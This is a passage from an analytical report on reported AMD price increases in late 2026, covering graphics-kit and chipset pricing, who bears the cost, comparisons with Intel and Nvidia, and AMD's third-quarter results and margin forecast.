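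Sellers can also move first. The FPS Review's *ASUS Quietly Raises Radeon RX 9070 XT Prices by Up to 17.5%* describes an increase of about $140 in ASUS's American store at a time when AMD had added only $20 to the cost of the card. Other retailers had not yet followed. A year before the October 2026 increase, the opposite had happened, according to PCGamesN's *AMD graphics card prices rumored to rise*: card makers absorbed a small increase from AMD and shoppers noticed nothing. (Tom's Hardware's account had AMD absorbing it instead.)

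Nvidia's supply problems gave sellers of Radeon cards another reason to charge more. 吕 describes severe shortages of GeForce RTX 50 cards in September and October, and HardverFokusz.hu put the price of an RTX 5090 at around €6,500. Funk (2026) notes in *AMD Radeon GPU Prices May Spike Again Next Month* that Radeon cards were easier to find. Olšan found that Nvidia's RTX 5070 Ti cost up to 50% more than the RX 9070 XT, so shops still had room to raise the Radeon's price.

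Demand alone can move Radeon prices a lot. After GeForce cards ran short in Japan in late 2025, the RX 9070 XT cost as much as 45% more there in January 2026 than in December, according to Notebookcheck. Neither TSMC nor AMD had changed its prices by nearly that much in a month. Radeon prices in Japan then eased when gamers stopped buying.

Discounts can hide a price increase for weeks. On 6 October, five days after AMD reportedly raised its kit prices, an ASUS RX 9070 GRE was on sale in the United States for $529, less than its launch price (Bendle, 2026, *AMD's Radeon RX 9070 GRE graphics card crashes below original MSRP*). The seller may have been clearing old stock. When a discount ends, prices can appear to rise even if AMD hasn't raised its own. In August, *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) listed a lack of sales among the reasons cards were so expensive.

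Outside the United States, exchange rates can change the cost of a card even when its dollar price stays the same. A $600 card costs a European importer €545 when a euro buys $1.10, and €571, almost 5% more, when a euro buys $1.05.

The October increase in shop prices is poor evidence that TSMC's wafer prices were the cause, even though ChannelGate predicted the right quarter, because many other things affect those prices. The increase also came three months before the best-supported starting date for TSMC's new prices.

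### Another increase in November?

On 30 October, news sites began reporting that AMD would raise its kit prices again in November. The story spread much as the September one had. ChannelGate posted it on WeChat, harukaze5719 translated it on X, and hardware sites in several languages picked it up from there or through VideoCardz.

In September, ChannelGate had attributed the planned fourth-quarter increase to TSMC, but this time it cited memory prices. According to IT之家, it reported that AMD reviews its kit prices every quarter against the cost of GPUs and memory, and that the third-quarter rise in GDDR6 prices had led AMD to keep raising its prices in the fourth. Wafer prices could still have played a part, since the review includes GPU costs, but ChannelGate gave a figure only for the increase in memory costs.

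The new report also implies two increases in one quarter, which doesn't fit well with a quarterly review. AMD may have split one quarterly adjustment into two parts, since IT之家 describes the November step as completing the increase in kit prices. In that case, October's kit increase was only the first part, and the size of the full adjustment is unknown. ChannelGate expected the November part to be fairly large but gave no percentage.

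It is unclear whether AMD went through with the price rise. AMD had not confirmed the plan when InternetUA reported it, and the articles published between 30 October and 1 November were all forecasts. ChannelGate had already been wrong about the timing of an earlier increase, which AMD reportedly postponed from July to August.

Shop prices in late November would be hard to interpret in any case because of the sales. Tom's Hardware's *Best Black Friday 2026 gaming GPU deals* described a "GPU pricing crisis", and its *Best Cyber Monday 2026 gaming GPU deals* described a "GPU shortage", so cards were evidently still expensive. A November increase could explain this, but so could shops still passing on October's increase or a continuing shortage of Nvidia's cards.

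### Chipsets, accelerators and Ryzen

The Chinese price list and Hardware Unboxed's survey include only graphics cards, and ChannelGate's November report is about kits. None of the three includes November or December prices for Ryzen processors, motherboards or chipsets, so they neither support nor contradict what ChannelGate wrote about chipsets in September.

An increase in chipset prices would be easy to miss in motherboard prices. If a motherboard sells for $200 and its chipset costs the maker $30, a 10% increase adds $3 to the maker's costs. That is 1.5% of the shop price, less than an ordinary weekend discount, and the maker could absorb it to avoid losing sales. ChannelGate's informants should have seen the new chipset price on their invoices if AMD had charged it, so the lack of any mention in the November report is slight evidence against an increase. But that report was about graphics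 cards, and chipsets may not have come up.

This gap matters because chipsets and boxed processors are sold without memory, so their prices would be a better test of whether TSMC's increase raised AMD's prices than graphics card prices are. Accelerators have no street price to compare with the rise reported in September.

Ryzen prices are public, though ChannelGate never said that AMD had announced an increase for them. The article that 中华网 reprinted in September predicted that higher wafer costs would reach consumer processors sooner or later, but it gave no date, so stable prices in November could not disprove it. Higher prices would not show that wafer costs were the cause, because Intel's planned October increase gave AMD room to charge more for Ryzen whatever it was paying for wafers. Weak demand for PCs put downward pressure on prices, and a distributor with unsold processors might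 keep the old price even after AMD had raised its own.

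## Who bears the cost, and what did it do to AMD's business?

People who buy PCs and graphics cards probably bear most of an AMD price increase, either by paying more or by keeping their old machines longer. Large AI companies buy under negotiated contracts and probably bear little of it at first. AMD had a record quarter just before the reported increase was due, but its results are weak evidence of whether it passes its suppliers' price increases on to customers.

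### What decides who pays

When a supplier charges more, a company can absorb the extra cost or pass it on to its customers. It can pass on less if customers can easily wait or buy something else, and more if its rivals face the same increase, because they then have a reason to raise their prices too.

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published a simple model of such a market in 1838. Several companies sell the same product, and each decides how many units to make. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the price settles at:

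P = (a + C)/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of companies, C is the sum of their costs per unit, and a is the price at which nobody would buy. Suppose two companies make the same graphics chip, and the cost of making it rises by $15, roughly what a 10% wafer increase adds to an RX 9070 XT's chip. The price goes up by $5 if only one company's cost rises and by $10 if both companies' costs do. These amounts are only illustrative because real graphics cards aren't identical. But Nvidia also buys its wafers from TSMC, so graphics cards are closer to the second case.

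In a shortage, however, higher costs don't change AMD's best price. If AMD can get only 100,000 chips and buyers will take all of them at up to $400 each, its best price is $400 whether a chip costs it $150 or $165. The extra $15 comes out of AMD's profit. In practice, companies often charge less than buyers would pay and let delivery times grow, as happened with processors in the spring of 2026. A supplier's price increase then gives them an occasion to raise prices they could have raised anyway. A price rise during a shortage is therefore better evidence of strong demand than of higher costs.

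### PC buyers

Most people can put off buying a PC, and by autumn some were. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts on 3 November that PC sales to final buyers had slowed late in the third quarter because memory and other components cost more. "One would expect the consumer markets to be more sensitive to that," she said, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026).

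AMD's chips account for only a small part of the increase in PC prices. If a $1,000 PC contains a $200 processor, a 10% rise in the processor's price adds 2% to the cost of the PC. 李 argued that one more increase might hardly affect buyers' decisions when memory and storage prices were already rising. It could also lead a buyer to decide against the purchase, so the effect may depend on how close the buyer already was to their budget limit.

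AMD responded to the slowdown by shipping less. Su said AMD was matching its shipments to what shops and PC makers sold, so that unsold chips would not pile up, according to Kovar. This protects AMD's prices, since distributors with too much stock tend to discount it. It also reduces AMD's sales and leaves buyers with fewer bargains.

Businesses are probably less sensitive to price because many replace their PCs on a schedule. AMD is concentrating on them and on expensive consumer PCs, and is avoiding price competition at the cheap end of the market, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese summary and partial transcript of the earnings call. Intel is also moving away from cheap chips. It will probably discontinue its low-margin processors with small cores, according to supply-chain sources cited in Chen's *Intel CPU prices reportedly rising 10% again* (2026). Buyers at the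 cheap end may therefore lose some options, which would not show up in price surveys as an increase.

Graphics cards held up better than PCs. In the partial transcript, Su says sales of Radeon cards to final buyers rose from the second quarter to the third, although AMD's revenue from gaming graphics was lower than a year earlier. The third quarter included August, when AMD's kit price increase reportedly took effect. Demand may have withstood that increase, or shoppers may have bought early because they expected prices to rise further.

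### Board partners

Board partners have little profit with which to absorb an increase. Suppose a partner pays AMD $400 for a kit, spends $130 on everything else and sells the card to a distributor for $560, earning $30. If the kit goes up by 10%, or $40, the partner loses $10 on every card unless it raises its price. To keep earning $30, it would have to charge the distributor $600, about 7% more.

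These figures are hypothetical, but they show why partners' thin margins make them likely to pass AMD's increases on to buyers. A partner can absorb a few dollars for a few weeks to win sales from a competitor, but not $40, and competing makers of Radeon cards are also paying AMD more.

Partners also have few alternatives, since only AMD makes Radeon chips. ASUS can shift toward its GeForce cards, but Sapphire makes only Radeon cards. GeForce chips were also scarce. TechSpot reported in November that board makers were running out of RTX 50 chips and that distributors in China were offering the much older RTX 3060 instead.

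AMD has reason not to raise prices too much for its partners. It needs them to build and sell its cards, and lists this reliance as a risk in its second-quarter results. It can also offset part of an increase for a favoured partner with a rebate.

### Would a general notice reach Instinct prices?

A notice to distributors and card makers probably did not change what the largest buyers pay for Instinct accelerators. These buyers agree quantities and delivery dates with AMD long in advance. AMD and its customers plan to install about 3 gigawatts of AMD's chips in 2027, and Su said they were planning the sites and power supply together. AMD doesn't publish the prices in these contracts or say whether those prices rise with component costs.

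The price per chip is also only one part of AMD's deals with some customers. AMD has committed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD accelerators, and it invested $1 billion in Meta's latest share offering, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*. A 10% price increase on a $10 billion order would bring in $1 billion, the same amount AMD put into Meta. AMD also gives some customers share warrants, which further complicate the price. The warrants' value on AMD's books changed by $1.1 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*.

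AMD could still ask for higher prices in new contracts. An AI company with a building and power supply ready loses money while it waits for chips, so it may accept a higher price. For this reason, 李 expected accelerator buyers to have little room to bargain. But the largest buyers can turn to Nvidia or design their own chips, and AMD is still trying to win orders away from Nvidia. OpenAI is already building its own accelerators, though it chose AMD's server processors to run alongside the first of them.

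If existing contracts fix the price AMD charges, AMD bears the higher cost until they expire. For a typical accelerator, a 10% wafer price increase would lower the gross margin by about 0.6 percentage points, assuming it started at AMD's company-wide 56%. A 10% rise in HBM prices would lower it by about 2.8 points, because memory makes up far more of the accelerator's cost. 东方财富网 also cites HBM, rather than wafers, as its example of the rising component costs that put pressure on AMD's profits.

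Smaller buyers are more exposed to the increase. In the fourth quarter, HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were due to start shipping AMD's Helios systems, which are racks of accelerators and processors sold as a unit. AMD also sells the Instinct MI350P for companies that want to add AI to their existing servers, and Radeon AI PRO graphics cards for running models locally. A general notice could plausibly cover products like these. They may be what ChannelGate meant by "AI accelerators" in its post, which would explain how its informants knew about the increase. Neither ChannelGate nor AMD has said so.

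### Intel and Nvidia

Intel began raising its processor prices at the end of 2025, months before TSMC's price talks of June 2026. Murtaza (2026) reports in *A third round of Intel CPU price hikes could land* that Intel raised PC processor prices by about 10% early in the year and raised the prices of selected PC and server chips in July. Intel confirmed the July increase and attributed it to supply costs and demand. Shilov (2026) reports in *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs* that some of Intel's Xeon server processors went up by more than $1,000.

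TechSpot's *Intel's CPUs could get 10% more expensive next month* (2026) gives the July price changes for two desktop processors that had been on sale for only a few months.

| Processor | Old recommended price | New recommended price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Ultra 7 270K Plus | $299 | $339–349 | 13–17% |
| Core Ultra 5 250K Plus | $199 | $219–229 | 10–15% |

The next increase, about 10% on Intel's PC processors, was due on 5 October. 李 wrote that Intel had announced it, but the figure came from supply-chain sources and there was no confirmed list of models. The evidence for it was therefore about as strong as the evidence for AMD's increase.

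The most likely cause of these increases is demand for servers. A higher TSMC price cannot be the main reason for all of them, because Intel makes many of its own chips. Demand for PCs can't be the reason either, because Intel expected the PC market to shrink by more than 10% in 2026. According to TechSpot, Intel was giving priority to profitable server processors in its own factories, which left less capacity for PC chips. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was also reviewing prices and products to raise margins. AMD faces a similar choice about how to use the wafers it gets from TSMC, so it had a reason to raise its PC chip prices even if its wafers cost no more.

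The comparison with Intel has two weaknesses. Intel also buys some of its silicon from TSMC, including the main die of the Core Ultra 200S desktop processors, so TSMC's prices affect part of its range too. And an increase in AMD's costs can help Intel raise its own prices. In Cournot's model, the company whose costs didn't change can still charge $5 more. Li (2026), in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, described a discussion of this possibility in July. This effect could help explain Intel's October increase, but not the ones it made before TSMC's talks began.

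Nvidia's position is closer to AMD's, because both buy wafers from TSMC and sell graphics chips for cards that need a lot of memory. GeForce cards rose the most in price in the summer of 2026, months before TSMC's new prices were due, and reports from China blamed memory. If Nvidia stopped bundling memory with its chips, as rumoured, its partners had to pay the higher memory prices directly, and GeForce cards could have become more expensive even if Nvidia charged no more for the chip.

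In the summer, AMD was reportedly reluctant to raise prices before Nvidia did, which suggests that it bases Radeon prices on Nvidia's prices as well as its own costs.

### AMD's third quarter

AMD's third quarter ended on 26 September, nine days after harukaze5719 relayed ChannelGate's report on X and before the increase was due to start. The results therefore show AMD's business before the reported rise, but they include the August increase in kit prices if AMD went through with it.

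Revenue was $13.4 billion, 45% more than a year earlier. The figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from AMD (2025) or follow from the growth rates that Blackwood gives.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9.2 billion | $11.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Gross margin (non-GAAP) | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| Data-centre revenue | $4.3 billion | $6.7 billion | $8.5 billion |
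| Data-centre operating income | $1,074 million | $2,103 million | $2,882 million |
| PC processor and chipset revenue | $2.8 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Gaming revenue | $1,290 million | $779 million | $773 million |
| Client and gaming operating income | $867 million | $582 million | $573 million |

Operating income is revenue minus the cost of the goods and expenses such as research and marketing. The non-GAAP margin excludes some accounting charges, mainly for past acquisitions. AMD's gross margin was 54% with those charges included.

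Data-centre revenue rose by 97% in a year, and the segment's operating margin rose from 25% to 34%. In the client and gaming segment, which covers PC chips, graphics cards and console chips, revenue fell by 8% and operating income fell by 34%.

Rising costs may partly explain that fall in profit. The segment's revenue was about $320 million lower than a year earlier and its operating income was $294 million lower, so its total costs barely changed even though it sold less. More expensive memory in the kits, higher spending on research and marketing, or a change in which chips AMD sold could each explain some of this, but the published figures don't separate these causes.

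The segment's operating margin was about 21% in the third quarter of 2025. It had fallen to about 15% by the second quarter of 2026 and stayed there in the third. AMD may have raised kit prices enough to cover the rise in its memory costs. Stronger sales of laptop processors, which contain no DRAM, could also have kept the margin steady.

Most of the 40% fall in Gaming revenue came from lower sales of the chips AMD designs for game consoles, which sell less as a console generation ages, rather than from higher graphics card prices. Gaming revenue was also almost the same as in the second quarter, when it was already down 31% from a year earlier. AMD does not report graphics card revenue separately.

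### What AMD's management said

Su talked more about supply than prices. She had visited Taiwan in October to meet TSMC and other suppliers, and said AMD had secured the wafers, packaging, memory and other parts it needed for much higher sales. Wheatley contrasts this with Intel, whose shares had just fallen more than 30% on a weak forecast and doubts about whether it could meet demand. But 东方财富网 reports that AMD's management also said demand exceeded supply. Both statements can be true if AMD has enough parts for the growth it forecasts but could sell even more.

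Su said that higher component prices were making whole PCs more expensive and slowing sales. In Kovar's account of the call, Su neither confirms nor denies an increase in AMD's own prices and doesn't mention TSMC's wafer prices.

AMD expects the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall by at least 10% in 2027, though it hopes to do better than the market. It also expects little relief from memory prices. According to TechSpot, Intel expects no improvement in the memory shortage next year, and SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030.

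For AMD as a whole, however, Su expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, with server processor sales doubling and AI accelerator sales growing faster. The chief financial officer, Jean Hu, expects data centres to bring in more than 80% of revenue. AMD therefore risks less by charging PC buyers more. If some of them stop buying, AMD can use some of the wafers this frees for server chips, which appear to earn it more. It cannot move all of them, because its newest server processors use more advanced nodes than its current desktop chips.

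AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time* (Dina, 2026) compares this with Intel's forecast of $15–16 billion.

### What the forecast implies about a 10% rise

AMD also expects its gross margin to fall from 56% to about 55% in the fourth quarter. It made this forecast on 3 November, a month after the reported increase was due to begin, so the forecast should already reflect the new prices.

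If AMD had raised every price by 10% with the same costs and product mix, its margin would have risen to 60%. For the margin to be 55%, as forecast, its cost per chip would have had to rise by 12.5%. A 10% wafer increase couldn't cause that even if wafers were AMD's only cost, and TSMC's new prices weren't due until January. A 10% increase across all of AMD's sales is therefore hard to reconcile with the forecast unless memory or other costs also rose steeply.

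A change in what AMD sells could also lower the margin. AMD expects accelerators to bring in more revenue than server processors for the first time in the fourth quarter, and accelerators probably earn less profit per dollar of sales because they contain a lot of bought-in memory. If accelerators earn a 45% margin and everything else earns 60%, the overall margin falls from 56% to 55% as accelerators grow from 27% to 33% of sales. Such a drop could hide the margin gained by raising prices on AMD's other products.

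An increase limited to graphics kits would hardly show up in AMD's results. Even if all of AMD's gaming revenue came from graphics cards, a 10% increase throughout the third quarter would have added only about $70 million to revenue and about 0.2 points to gross margin, too little to see in a figure rounded to the nearest whole percentage.

TSMC's January price increase will still take months to show up in AMD's margin. AMD's inventory had grown to $11.5 billion by the end of the third quarter, mainly for its data-centre business. That inventory would last about four and a half months at the cost of sales implied by AMD's fourth-quarter forecast.

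Building up that stock uses cash. Dina reports that AMD's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in equipment, fell by almost two-thirds even as revenue reached a record. In *AMD's data center surge shifts growth toward AI systems*, Hsiao (2026) says the next test is whether AMD can generate more cash from its growth in AI systems without lowering margins. Larger accelerator orders would make that harder if AMD has to buy expensive memory months before customers pay for the finished systems.
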